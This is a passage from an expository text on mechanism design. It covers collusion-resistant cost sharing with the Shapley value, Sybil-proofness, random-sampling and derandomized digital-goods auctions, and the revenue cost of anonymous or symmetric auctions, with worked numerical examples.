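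The seller can still offer the painting at fixed prices to one person after another, as with the museum's right of first refusal, but this denies the collector consumer sovereignty. The museum must also lose if it bids exactly its price of 100. Otherwise it could bid less and let the collector buy the painting without making itself worse off.

### Why equal shares resist collusion

With the recorded lectures, one person's access doesn't exclude anyone else, so collusion is easier to prevent. The VCG rule doesn't prevent it, and Moulin and Shenker point out that some manipulations of that rule need no coordination. Suppose two people value the lectures at 0.7 and 0.6. If the first bids 1 and the second bids honestly, the first still pays 0.4, but the second's price falls from 0.3 to zero. Coordination matters when the values add up to less than 1. Two people with values of 0.3 can both get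 free access by bidding 1, but if only one of them does so, that person pays 0.7.

The Shapley value mechanism resists all such coalitions. A formula for dividing the cost of each possible group is called *cross-monotonic* if nobody's share rises when someone joins. Any mechanism that uses such a formula and serves the largest group whose members all accept their shares also resists these coalitions.

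Moulin and Shenker's proof compares two groups. Let S be the group that gets in when everyone is honest. Suppose a coalition's lies produce the group S′ instead and leave no member of the coalition worse off. Now consider everyone who belongs to S or S′:

- Members of S accept their shares in S, and their shares in the combined group are no higher.
- Members of S′ outside the coalition bid honestly, so they accept their shares in S′. Members inside the coalition do no worse than before, so they don't pay more than their values. Again, their shares in the combined group are no higher.

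Everyone in the combined group would therefore accept their share. But S is the largest group with this property, so S′ must lie inside S. Shares in a smaller group are never lower, so nobody gains.

Moulin's theorem, described earlier, is the converse. For submodular costs, every budget-balanced, group-strategyproof mechanism with individual rationality, no positive transfers and consumer sovereignty gives people the same welfare as one of these formulas.

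### How consumer sovereignty produces a formula

Under that theorem, payments depend only on who wins, not on how much anyone bids. Suppose a mechanism serves a group S and every member pays less than they bid. We can change the bids in two steps without changing what the members pay.

1. Everyone outside S refuses the service. They had nothing before and have nothing now, so group-strategyproofness doesn't allow the change to help a member of S. It can't hurt one either, because going back to the old bids would then help that member.
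2. The members of S raise their bids, one at a time, to a level that wins whatever the others bid. A winner who bids more still pays the same price. By the same reasoning as before, nobody else's price changes.

The final bids depend only on S, so the prices do too. We can also use these bids to make the mechanism serve any group, so the formula defines a share for every member of every group.

This step uses uniform consumer sovereignty, because all members of S need winning bids at the same time. If the budget balances exactly, the weaker version is enough, because it then implies the uniform one, as it did for the lectures. Pountourakis and Vidali make no assumption about costs or the budget, and state the uniform version explicitly.

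The other part of the theorem is that nobody's share rises when someone joins. Suppose an internet connection costs 6 for either of two neighbours alone and 8 for both, and the formula charges them 7 and 1 when both connect. The first neighbour's share rises from 6 to 7 when the second joins. If the first values a connection at 6.5 and the second at 3, neither gets one. The second is willing to join for 1, which raises the first's share to 7, more than the first will pay. Without the first, the second would have to pay 6, which is also too much. But if the second bids zero, the first can connect alone for 6 and gain 0.5, while the second loses nothing.

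### Equal shares without a fairness condition

None of this requires equal treatment, since unequal shares and priority orders also qualify.

Moulin and Shenker prove that among all cross-monotonic formulas for a submodular cost, only the Shapley value achieves the smallest worst-case welfare loss. For the lectures, the Shapley value means equal shares. A designer who wants to balance the budget, prevent collusion and minimize the worst-case welfare loss will therefore treat people equally, even if equal treatment was not a goal.

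If people impose different costs, fairness alone no longer determines the formula. Suppose it costs 4 to connect one house to a network, 10 to connect another and 12 to connect both. Under the Shapley value, the first house pays 3 and the second pays 9. Under the egalitarian solution of Dutta and Ray, which makes payments as equal as possible without charging any group more than its stand-alone cost, they pay 4 and 8. Both formulas are cross-monotonic.

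### Favours from indifferent bidders

Tie-breaking matters much more once people can collude, because someone who bids exactly their threshold can help a friend at no cost.

Suppose two people bid their true values of 0.9 and 0.5 for the lectures under equal shares. If ties lose, meaning that a bid equal to the price is rejected, nobody gets in. The second person could instead bid 0.6 and pay 1/2, which would leave them no better or worse off and give the first person a gain of 0.4. Ties must therefore win to prevent this collusion. In the piano workshop with a fixed order, ties must lose. If the first customer values the service at exactly 1, buying it gains them nothing but raises the second customer's price from 1 to 2. If ties won, the first customer could help the second by bidding less.

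These examples illustrate cross-monotonic shares and sequential mechanisms, the two families Juarez found. A rule that never serves anyone is also group-strategyproof and satisfies either tie-breaking rule, so a characterisation of this kind must either assume consumer sovereignty or allow infinite shares.

Pountourakis and Vidali allow any cost function and don't fix a tie-breaking rule in advance. They find that some group-strategyproof mechanism can use a given set of shares exactly when the shares meet three conditions, which they call *fence monotonicity*. The first condition concerns a set L of people who must get the service and a larger set U of people who may. Among the groups that include all of L and nobody outside U, at least one must give each member the lowest share that member has in any of these groups.

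To see why, suppose the members of L bid enough to be sure of winning, everyone outside U refuses, and the rest bid exactly their lowest possible shares. The rest can't gain anything, so they can act in whatever way most helps a member of L. By bidding very high or refusing, they can make any group in the range the winning group. If the mechanism didn't already give each member of L their lowest share, some coalition would profit. This argument again uses the uniform version of consumer sovereignty.

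### How much of the cost can the mechanism recover?

Cross-monotonic formulas can balance the budget for any submodular cost, but they may collect much less than the full cost when it is not submodular. Suppose a boat costs 1 to hire and has one adult seat and one child seat. The number of boats needed is the number of adults or the number of children, whichever is larger.

When one adult and one child go, they pay 1 in total, x from the child and 1 − x from the adult. If shares can't rise as the group grows, one adult and ten children pay at most 1 − x + 10x, while ten adults and one child pay at most 10(1 − x) + x. These two limits add up to 11, but each trip costs 10, so on at least one trip the payments cover no more than 55% of the cost. With larger groups, this figure approaches half. Charging some children more than others doesn't help, because the same limit holds on average over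 all trips of this kind.

This is an *edge-cover* problem, in which each unit of cost can serve a particular pair of people. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) developed a general technique for finding such limits. They showed that no cross-monotonic formula can guarantee recovering more than a third of the cost when the problem is to decide where to open facilities and which users to connect to each. A provider who must cover the whole cost could triple the shares of a formula that reaches this limit, but might then collect up to three times the cost.

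Group-strategyproofness itself doesn't always cause the loss. In *On Budget-Balanced Group-Strategyproof Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, Immorlica and Pountourakis (2012) constructed a group-strategyproof mechanism for edge cover that recovers the full cost, whereas cross-monotonic formulas recover only half. Its cost shares sometimes rise when someone joins, but they used Pountourakis and Vidali's characterisation to show that it still resists collusion.

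| Problem | Mechanisms considered | Largest share of the cost they can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any submodular cost | Cross-monotonic | All of it |
| Edge cover | Cross-monotonic | 1/2 |
| Edge cover | All group-strategyproof | All of it |
| Facility location | Cross-monotonic | 1/3 |
| One set-cover example | All group-strategyproof | At most 18/19 |

The set-cover example is also from Immorlica and Pountourakis. In set cover, each unit of cost can serve a larger set of people.

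Pountourakis and Vidali give a much worse case with three people. Serving any one person costs 10. Serving the first together with either of the others costs only 1, serving the second and third costs 110, and serving all three costs 1,110. Any group-strategyproof mechanism that never collects more than the cost will sometimes collect less than a tenth of it. Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the guaranteed share as small as we like. The example is artificial, since serving two people can cost less than serving one of them. Schoppmann shows that when costs depend only on the number of people served, a group-strategyproof mechanism can always collect exactly the cost for up to three people, but not always for more.

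These limits don't assume equal treatment, but they all need some form of consumer sovereignty. Without it, a mechanism could serve nobody and trivially recover its full cost, which would be zero. The bounds for cross-monotonic formulas include this condition because the formulas assign finite shares to every group.

Schoppmann also finds that requiring protection only against small coalitions doesn't make the requirement much easier to meet. If payments depend only on who wins, a mechanism that resists every pair of colluders resists coalitions of any size. A small change in the assumptions about people's preferences makes a larger difference. If people would rather have the service than not when the price equals their value, a collusion-resistant mechanism can balance its budget exactly for any cost function. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from people who are indifferent to winning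 at that price.

Other designers accept less protection. Birmpas, Markakis and Schäfer (2022), in *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains*, require only weak group-strategyproofness when people share several goods at once. Georgiou and Swamy require only truthfulness and find that this leaves far more freedom to use existing algorithms.

### Bribes

Group-strategyproofness assumes that colluders can't pay each other. Suppose three people value the lectures at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.3. If they bid honestly under equal shares, none of them gets the lectures. If the first person pays the third 0.05 to bid 0.34, all three get in at 1/3 each. The third person pays about 0.03 more than the lectures are worth to them, but the bribe more than covers the loss. The first person gains about 0.52 after paying the bribe.

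Schoppmann notes that, by Schummer's results, preventing bribes would leave only trivial mechanisms, in which nobody's gain depends on what anyone else does.

### One person with two names

A bidder who can invent identities can manipulate the mechanism without an accomplice. Suppose two people value the lectures at 0.7 and 0.4. The Shapley value mechanism serves nobody, because the second person won't pay 1/2 and the first won't pay the full cost of 1. If the first person adds a second identity that bids 0.34, all three bids are above 1/3, so both people get in. The first pays 2/3 for two identities, and the second pays 1/3.

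The mechanism treats all three names equally, but the two people pay different amounts, which can happen even when they have the same value. If both value the lectures at 0.7, each pays 1/2 when both bid honestly. If one of them adds the extra identity, that person pays 2/3 and the other pays 1/3.

Computer scientists call invented identities *Sybils*, and a mechanism is *Sybil-proof* if nobody can gain by using them. An earlier paper by Mazorra and Della Penna, *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), showed that the Shapley value mechanism, the VCG rule and the hybrid of the two are not Sybil-proof for a good like the lectures. The VCG rule is especially vulnerable because anyone can get in free by entering two names that both bid 1, whatever the others do.

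A second-price auction has the opposite weakness. Another bidder can lower the winner's price by bidding less, but an extra bid that the winner submits under an invented identity can only raise it. Mazorra gives this auction as an example of a Sybil-proof mechanism.

### The price of preventing false identities

The Shapley value mechanism isn't Sybil-proof, so by the uniqueness theorem of Dobzinski and colleagues, a designer who wants to prevent false identities must give up exact budget balance, equal treatment, consumer sovereignty or upper semi-continuity.

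Mazorra studies mechanisms that are deterministic, truthful, individually rational, anonymous, upper semi-continuous and Sybil-proof. He proves that the worst-case ratio of their social cost to the minimum possible grows at least linearly with the number of people n, even if the mechanism is allowed to run a deficit. If it is not, the ratio is at least (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 for a hundred people, compared with 5.2 for equal shares when nobody can invent identities.

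We can follow the proof for mechanisms without a deficit by adding people one at a time. A single person with a value of 0.99 can't be served, because they won't cover the cost. Now add a person with a value of 0.49, and suppose the mechanism serves someone.

- The new person must be among the winners. Otherwise, the first person would win only because of a losing bid, and could have entered that bid under a false name. (Upper semi-continuity deals with ties at this step.)
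- The new person therefore faces a threshold of at most 0.49 when the other bid is 0.99.
- If the first person were alone, they could enter two names that both bid 0.99. By anonymity, each name would face a threshold of at most 0.49, so both would win and pay at most 0.98 in total. The first person would gain at least 0.01 by cheating.

A Sybil-proof mechanism must therefore serve nobody when two people have values of 0.99 and 0.49. The same argument applies each time we add another person with a value of 0.49. With n people, the mechanism loses a total value of 0.99 + 0.49(n − 1), although it could have served everyone at a cost of 1. As the values approach 1 and 1/2, the ratio of lost value to this cost approaches (n + 1)/2.

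Mazorra also describes a mechanism that achieves this bound. If at least two people bid 1/2 or more, everyone who does so gets in and pays 1/2. Otherwise, anyone who bids at least 1 gets in alone and pays the full cost. A lone winner could use a false name to lower their price from 1 to 1/2, but they would also pay 1/2 for the false name and so gain nothing. The mechanism is also group-strategyproof and satisfies equal treatment and consumer sovereignty. However, it is not exactly budget-balanced, since a hundred winners would pay a total of 50 for lectures that cost 1.

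### Living with false identities

In the example with values of 0.7 and 0.4, the false identity lowered the social cost from 1.1 to 1, and both people gained. Mazorra proves that if people use false identities sensibly, the social cost of the Shapley value mechanism is never higher than with honest bids. Its worst-case ratio is therefore still H_n, where n is the number of real people.

A bidder with value v who uses false identities sensibly bids v under one name, at most v/2 under a second, at most v/3 under a third, and so on. The bidder then never pays more than v in total, because if three names win, for example, each pays at most v/3. Mazorra shows that for any other set of bids, some set of this kind does at least as well whatever the other bidders do.

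For the lectures, the result follows from two cases. If honest bids would have produced the lectures, extra bids never remove anyone from the group, so the cost is still 1 and no more people are excluded. If only the extra bids cause the lectures to be produced, the winners together pay 1 and nobody pays more than their value, so their total value is at least 1 and producing the lectures is no worse than doing nothing. Mazorra's theorem also covers other submodular costs that depend only on the number of people.

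But the mechanism is no longer truthful, because the best number of names to use depends on what others bid. The next table shows this choice for the person with a value of 0.7.

| The other person's bid | Result with one bid of 0.7 | Result after adding a bid of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Doesn't get in | Doesn't get in |
| 0.4 | Doesn't get in | Pays 2/3, gains about 0.03 |
| 0.8 | Pays 1/2, gains 0.2 | Pays 2/3, gains about 0.03 |

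People must therefore act on their beliefs about each other. Mazorra's result holds even if these beliefs differ and are wrong, and even if nobody knows how many people are taking part. But it assumes that the beliefs have *full support*, which means that people never rule out any range of bids by the others.

Without this assumption, people might overbid. Suppose someone who values the lectures at 0.01 is certain that 200 others will bid 1. This person expects a price of about 0.005, so a bid of 1 seems just as good as an honest one. If nobody else turns up, the mechanism makes the lectures for this person alone, at a social cost of 1 instead of 0.01. Someone who thought it even slightly possible that nobody else would turn up would not bid more than 0.01.

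The bids must also stay secret until everyone has submitted theirs. Otherwise, people could respond to each other's bids, and the analysis would no longer apply. For groups that share a good over a public blockchain, where messages are visible, Mazorra suggests collecting bids in two stages. People first submit an encrypted commitment to their bid and a deposit, which could be as large as the cost of the good. They then reveal the bid, and anyone who doesn't reveal it in time loses the deposit.

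## What does equal treatment cost a seller, and do lotteries help?

A digital file that everyone gets free earns the seller nothing. If the seller wants revenue but doesn't know what the buyers' values are likely to be, a natural target is what the best single price would have earned. With ten bids of 10 and ninety bids of 1, the target is 100, which the seller could earn by charging either 10 or 1.

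A truthful auction must compute each person's price from the others' bids. The obvious way is to offer each person the price that would earn the most from everyone else. *Derandomization of Auctions* by Aggarwal, Fiat and colleagues (2011) gives an example where this loses most of the revenue, with ten bids of 10 and ninety bids of 1. Someone who bids 1 faces ten bids of 10 and eighty-nine of 1, so the best price is 10, and they refuse it. Someone who bids 10 faces nine bids of 10 and ninety of 1, so the best price is 1. The ten high bidders pay 1 each, and the seller earns 10 instead of the 100 that charging everyone 10 would earn.

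### Raising the bids one at a time

Every deterministic, truthful auction with equal treatment has this problem if it is individually rational and has no positive transfers. Suppose there are n buyers, each bidding either 1 or some larger number h.

We start with everyone bidding 1. If nobody buys, the seller earns nothing, although a price of 1 would have earned n. If somebody buys, they pay at most 1. Raising that person's bid to h doesn't change their threshold, so they still pay at most 1 and now gain at least h − 1.

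We then choose another low bidder who currently wins, raise their bid to h, and continue in this way. Each time, the person whose bid we have just raised pays at most 1. Everyone else who bids h must gain the same amount, so they all pay that same price. The process can end in two ways:

- *Some people still bid 1, but none of them wins.* If k people bid h, the seller earns at most k. A price of h would have earned hk.
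- *The low bidders never lose, so we raise every bid to h.* The seller earns at most n. A price of h would have earned hn.

In both cases, the seller earns at most 1/h of what was available. Since h can be as large as we like, the auction can't guarantee any fixed fraction. The argument needs only equal welfare for equals, not consumer sovereignty.

The result comes from *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, which states it for symmetric (anonymous) auctions. Aggarwal and colleagues give a version of the proof in which anonymity makes each price depend only on how many of the other bidders bid h. They also show that the auction still fails when it is allowed to fall short of the target by a fixed multiple of the highest bid.

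If the process stops with a single high bidder, h may seem an unfair target. No truthful auction can earn a fixed share of one enormous bid, because the price can't depend on that bid, even if it is drawn by lottery. Most of the literature therefore compares an auction's revenue with the revenue from the best single price that sells *at least two* copies.

Even against this weaker target, the auction can guarantee at most a 1/n fraction if h is at least n. With one high bidder and losing low bidders, the seller earns at most 1, while selling to everyone at a price of 1 would have earned n. An ordinary second-price auction earns at least the second-highest bid. A price that sells at least two copies can't exceed that bid, so it earns at most n times as much as the second-price auction. The second-price auction therefore achieves the 1/n bound, and the best guarantee under equal treatment for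 a hundred buyers is 1%.

### Learning the price from a random sample

Lotteries remove this obstacle. In the *random-sampling auction*, the seller assigns each bidder to one of two groups by tossing a coin, finds the single price that would raise the most revenue from each group, and offers that price to the other group. Bidders can't influence the price they are offered, so the auction is truthful. With ten bids of 10 and ninety of 1, both groups will usually contain several high bidders.

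The worst known case has two buyers with different bids, such as 5 and 3. The target revenue is 6, from selling two copies at 3. Half the time, both buyers are in the same group and the seller earns nothing. Otherwise, the low bidder refuses a price of 5 and the high bidder pays 3. The average revenue is 1.5, a quarter of the target.

Goldberg and Hartline conjectured that the auction always earns at least a quarter of the target. The first analysis guaranteed only 1/7600. *On the Competitive Ratio of the Random Sampling Auction* (Feige, Flaxman and colleagues, 2005) improved this to 1/15, and *On Random Sampling Auctions for Digital Goods* (Alaei, Malekian and Srinivasan, 2013) raised it to 1/4.68. The 2013 paper also proved the conjectured quarter when at least six buyers bid the best price or more, and 1/3.52 as the number of such buyers grows without limit. It also gave cases with arbitrarily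 many such buyers in which the auction earns less than 1/2.65 of the target.

Other lotteries do better. According to *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions* (2023), the best possible guarantee is 1/2.42 of the two-sale target, or about 41%. *Optimal Competitive Auctions* (2014) proved that some auction achieves it.

Even lotteries have a limit. Suppose two buyers have independent values, each at least z with probability 1/z for every z of 1 or more. A price of z then earns an average of z × 1/z = 1 from each buyer, and a price below 1 earns less, so no truthful auction can average more than 2. The target is twice the lower value. The lower value is at least z with probability 1/z², so it averages 2 and the target averages 4. Any truthful auction therefore earns at most half the target for some pair of values. With many buyers, the same method gives the figure of 2.42.

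The random-sampling auction gives people with equal bids the same chances, but not always the same result. Two people who both bid 10 may be put in different groups, so that one pays 1 and the other pays 10.

### A single coin is enough

A lottery can also succeed while treating equals equally after the draw. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an auction by Goldberg and Hartline that uses a single coin toss for the whole auction. It adapts the Shapley value mechanism, which can raise any revenue R that some single price could raise. The seller pretends that the file costs R and splits that cost equally among the largest group of bidders willing to pay their share.

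R is hard to choose without letting bidders influence their own prices. For each bidder, the auction takes the highest single-price revenue it could get from the other bidders alone, doubles it, and rounds down to the nearest number on one of two scales. The first scale is 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and the second is 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on. The coin flip sets the scale for all bidders.

With ten bids of 10 and ninety of 1, the best revenue from the other bidders is 99 for a high bidder and 100 for a low bidder. Doubling these figures gives 198 and 200.

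- On the first scale, both round down to 64. All hundred people share this amount and pay 0.64 each.
- On the second scale, both round down to 128. No single price can raise that much, so nobody buys.

The average revenue is 32. In general, if the best price sells at least two copies, removing one bidder reduces the best revenue by at most half. At least one scale then gives everyone the same R, and that R is between half the best revenue and the full amount. The seller gets at least half the best revenue with probability at least 1/2, so the average revenue is at least a quarter of the best revenue.

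Each scale gives a deterministic, anonymous auction. The impossibility result implies that each auction fails badly on some lists of bids, but the two never fail on the same list. So a seller can obtain a constant fraction in expectation by tossing a coin to choose between them, and both auctions satisfy equal treatment.

The result may still leave some bidders envying others. With sixteen bids of 2 and sixteen of 1, the first scale sells the file to the high bidders for 0.50 each but refuses the low bidders, even though they bid more than that price. Goldberg and Hartline (2003), in *Envy-Free Auctions for Digital Goods*, treat freedom from envy as a separate goal.

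### Replacing the coin with names

A seller who wants no lottery can instead treat bidders differently according to who they are. Aggarwal and colleagues use both scales at once and assign each bidder to one of them. The assignments alternate from the highest bid to the lowest, so about half the buyers at any price level are on the scale that works.

A bidder's own bid must not affect which scale they are assigned to. To ensure this, the auction lists the bidders in a fixed order by name. For each bidder, it replaces their bid with an infinite one and counts how many swaps of adjacent bids would sort the list from highest to lowest. It assigns the bidder to the first scale if the count is even and to the second if it is odd.

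| Bidder | Actual bid | List used for this bidder | Swaps | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | ∞, 9, 7 | 0 | First |
| Ben | 9 | 5, ∞, 7 | 2 | First |
| Cat | 7 | 5, 9, ∞ | 3 | Second |

The order from highest bid to lowest is Ben, Cat, Ann, so the scales are first, second, first. Ties follow the order of the names.

In the example with a hundred bids, fifty people pay 0.64 each, so the seller is certain to earn 32. The other fifty face a price of 128. When two people next to each other in the list both bid 10, one gets the file for 0.64 and the other gets nothing. The rule guarantees the seller a quarter of the best single-price revenue, minus the highest bid, which here is 25 − 10 = 15.

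Aggarwal and colleagues also prove that any truthful auction that uses lotteries can be replaced by a deterministic one that always earns at least a quarter of the original's expected revenue minus twice the highest bid. They start from a puzzle in which people see everyone's hat except their own and must guess its colour. With two people and two colours, one can guess the colour they see and the other can guess the opposite colour. Exactly one is then right, without any randomness, because they follow different rules. In an auction, a person's own bid corresponds to the hidden hat's colour, and the price the auction offers them corresponds to the guess.

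The general construction takes far too long to compute when there are many bidders, unlike the rule with alternating scales. In both, the guarantee is reduced by a multiple of the highest bid. Aggarwal and colleagues note that without a reduction like this, a deterministic auction can't guarantee a constant fraction of even the two-sale target, whether or not it uses names.

They acknowledge that treating people differently based on their names encourages them to misrepresent who they are. To remedy this, they first shuffle the names at random. Everyone then has the same chances, and the revenue guarantee holds for every shuffle.

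### The cost when the seller knows the bidders

So far, we have assumed that the seller knows nothing about the buyers. If someone selling one painting knows how each bidder's value is distributed, they can aim for a more demanding target, the expected revenue of Myerson's auction, which favours some bidders.

We return to the two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 2. We can calculate what each fairness condition costs the seller by choosing the best thresholds that condition allows.

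| Rule | Average revenue | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's auction | 0.646 | 100% |
| Second-price auction with personal reserves of 0.5 and 1 | 0.604 | 94% |
| Second-price auction with a common reserve of 0.75 | 0.557 | 86% |
| Posted price of about 0.82 | 0.544 | 84% |

The second rule is the best deterministic, truthful mechanism under equal welfare for equals, and the third is the best under anonymity. The posted price doesn't satisfy equal welfare, although it looks impartial. If two people both value the painting at 1, one gains 0.18 and the other gains nothing.

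Such costs have influenced policy debates. Deb and Pai cite McAfee and McMillan, who used the theory of optimal auctions in 1989 to argue against an international agreement that required governments to treat domestic and foreign suppliers equally.

The loss can be larger than in the previous example. Suppose a museum always values the painting at 1, while a collector values it at 100 with probability 1% and otherwise at zero. The best auction offers it to the collector for 100 and, if the collector refuses, to the museum for 1. It earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 on average. A single price of 1 or 100 earns only 1 on average, as does a second-price auction with either of those reserves.

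Researchers usually assume that the distributions are *regular*, which means that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's priority in Myerson's auction. (Spreading out the collector's low values suitably makes the last example regular without changing its figures.) Without this assumption, the ratio has no upper limit. We could add a third bidder who values the painting at 10,000 with probability 1/10,000, then a fourth with a still larger and rarer value, and so on. Each would add almost 1 to the optimal revenue, but the best single price would still earn only slightly more than 1.

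For regular distributions, an early result bounded the worst-case ratio at four. *Optimal Auctions vs. Anonymous Pricing* (2015) lowered the bound to e, about 2.72, and *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* (2018) helped establish the exact value for a single price, about 2.62. A second-price auction with a common reserve always earns at least as much as a posted price equal to that reserve, because competition can only raise what the winner pays. The 2.62 bound therefore applies to this auction too, but the auction's own exact ratio was still unknown when *Tight Revenue Gaps among Multi-Unit Mechanisms* (2021) surveyed the results.

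| What the seller offers | Simple rule | Optimal revenue divided by the rule's revenue, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One object, two bidders | Common reserve | 2 |
| One object, any number of bidders | Common reserve | Between 2.15 and 2.62 |
| One object, any number of bidders | Single price | 2.62 |
| One object, large market | Single price | 2.47 |
| k copies, large market | Single price | Approaches 2 as k grows |
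| k copies, any market | Single price | Grows like log k |

The figures for large markets come from *Anonymous Pricing in Large Markets* (Jin and Li, 2026). Jin and Li call a market large if no single buyer could provide more than a negligible share of the optimal revenue. They explain the logarithm in the last row using k buyers with known values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, down to 1/k, the same values that cause trouble in sharing the cost of the lectures. A seller who charges each buyer their own value earns 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, while any single price earns at most 1. With a hundred buyers, the ratio is 5.2. The buyer with value 1 provides about a fifth of the optimal revenue, so this market is not large.

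### Reserves that depend on the losing bids

Chen and Knyazev study anonymous second-price auctions with a *flexible reserve*, which depends on the losing bids.

In the museum example, the seller could set a reserve of 1 if the losing bid is below 1, and 100 otherwise. If the collector bids zero, the museum wins and pays 1. If the collector bids 100, the losing bid is the museum's 1, so the collector pays the reserve of 100. The average revenue is again 1.99. The rule is truthful and uses the same formula for both bidders, yet the museum can win for 1 while the collector must pay 100, because the seller knows that a losing bid of 1 can only have come from the museum.

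Chen and Knyazev report that when bidders' values have different distributions, the best flexible reserve earns strictly more than any fixed one, except in special cases. The size of the gain depends on how much a bid reveals about who made it. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. The first bidder is then twice as likely as the second to make any particular bid below 1. Because this ratio is the same for every such bid, the seller has no reason to vary the reserve with the amount bid, and a fixed reserve of 0.75 is best.

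They also prove that the best flexible reserve maximises revenue among all mechanisms whose outcomes are free of discrimination. Kazumura and colleagues describe this result as assuming anonymity and *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, which requires only that honesty be best on average, given a bidder's beliefs about the others. This weaker form of truthfulness doesn't help the seller as long as the outcome must depend impartially on people's *values*, but it helps a great deal if only the treatment of *bids* must be impartial.

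### Impartial rules with biased outcomes

In a truthful mechanism, people with equal values submit equal bids, so treating equal bids equally also means treating those people equally. This doesn't hold in Deb and Pai's sealed-bid auctions, where the highest bid wins and payments don't depend on bidders' names, because people with equal values can bid differently. One of these auctions produces the same allocation and average payments as Myerson's auction.

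In their example, buyer 1's value is uniform between 2 and 4, and buyer 2's is uniform between 1 and 2. The seller wants each buyer to bid their priority in Myerson's auction, which is 2v − 4 for buyer 1 and 2v − 2 for buyer 2. Buyer 1's bids are then uniform between 0 and 4, and buyer 2's between 0 and 2. The following payments apply whether a bidder wins or loses:

| Own bid b | Rival's bid | Payment |
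|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Below 1 | 2.5b + 0.25b² |
| 0 to 2 | 1 or more | −0.5b, so the bidder receives money |
| Above 2 | Any bid from 0 to 2 | 2.5 |

A buyer who bids 1 pays 2.75 if the rival bids below 1 and receives 0.50 otherwise. Buyer 2 bids below 1 half the time, so buyer 1 expects to pay (2.75 − 0.50)/2 = 1.125. Buyer 1 bids below 1 only a quarter of the time, so buyer 2 expects to pay 2.75/4 − 0.75 × 0.50, or about 0.31. Buyer 1 therefore pays more than three times as much on average for the same bid under the same formula. These averages equal what each buyer would pay in Myerson's auction, so neither gains by bidding differently within their expected range. The seller deters bids outside these ranges with large penalties.

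The outcome is heavily biased toward buyer 2. If both buyers value the object at 2, buyer 1 bids 0 and buyer 2 bids 2, so buyer 2 wins. Buyer 2 also wins if buyer 1 values the object at 2.4 and buyer 2 values it at 1.9, because buyer 1 bids 0.8 and buyer 2 bids 1.8.

The threshold argument doesn't apply here. It relies on buyers with the same value making the same bid, but these two buyers bid differently even when their values are equal. It also assumes that each buyer faces a fixed take-it-or-leave-it price once the others have bid. In this auction, a bid is best only on average, and the buyer may regret it afterwards. If buyer 1 bids 0.8 and buyer 2 bids 0.9, buyer 1 loses and still pays 2.16.

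Deb and Pai prove that this method works for almost any rule that converts each person's value into an index, never lowers the index when the value rises, and gives the object to the person with the highest index, if that index is above a minimum. The method fails only if two bidders have the same distribution of bids but would have to pay different average amounts for the same bid. The two would then have the same beliefs about each other's bids, so an impartial formula couldn't charge them differently.

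One exception is when the seller tries to offset a buyer's disadvantage exactly. Suppose one buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the other's is uniform between 1 and 2, and the seller wants to add 1 to the weaker buyer's bid. The two distributions of adjusted bids are then identical, so no symmetric auction achieves this outcome. A symmetric auction could achieve the seller's desired outcome if the seller wanted to add 0.99 instead.

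Forbidding payments to or from losers can stop the seller in the first example from maximising revenue. A bid of 2 from buyer 1 always exceeds buyer 2's bid, but the same bid from buyer 2 exceeds buyer 1's only half the time. In both cases, the lower bid is uniform between 0 and 2. If only winners pay, buyer 1's average payment for a bid of 2 must therefore be exactly twice buyer 2's, but Myerson's auction requires 2.5 from buyer 1 and 0.75 from buyer 2.

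This restriction alone blocks few outcomes, because a small change in the distribution of low bids usually makes the required payments possible. Deb and Pai suggest also forbidding subsidies to winners, and they show that a seller can't always maximise revenue if nobody may ever pay more than their value. The method also requires bidders to know how each other's values are distributed, and the auction may have other equilibria that the seller doesn't want. In an online appendix, Deb and Pai show that a seller can achieve some additional outcomes on average by tossing a coin between auction formats and announcing the result before the bidding.

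### Asking bidders who they are

In *Symmetric mechanism design*, Azrieli and Jain (2018) let the designer use any symmetric mechanism, not just a sealed-bid auction. They find that when people act on their beliefs about each other, requiring symmetry typically doesn't restrict the designer much.

Deb and Pai give a simple example of the extra freedom. A seller who wants to favour the museum over the collector asks each of them for a value and a name, and favours whoever says "museum". The rule is symmetric because swapping the two messages swaps the outcomes. If both give the same name, the seller fines them both. The collector expects the museum to be honest, so the collector has no reason to lie.

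Answering honestly is best only because of that expectation. If the museum said "collector", the collector would gain by saying "museum" and taking the favoured position. Truthfulness requires honesty to be best whatever the others do, so the scheme fails. Deb and Pai add that a court could easily object to a mechanism that asks bidders to identify themselves, so they study auctions in which bidders submit only a number.
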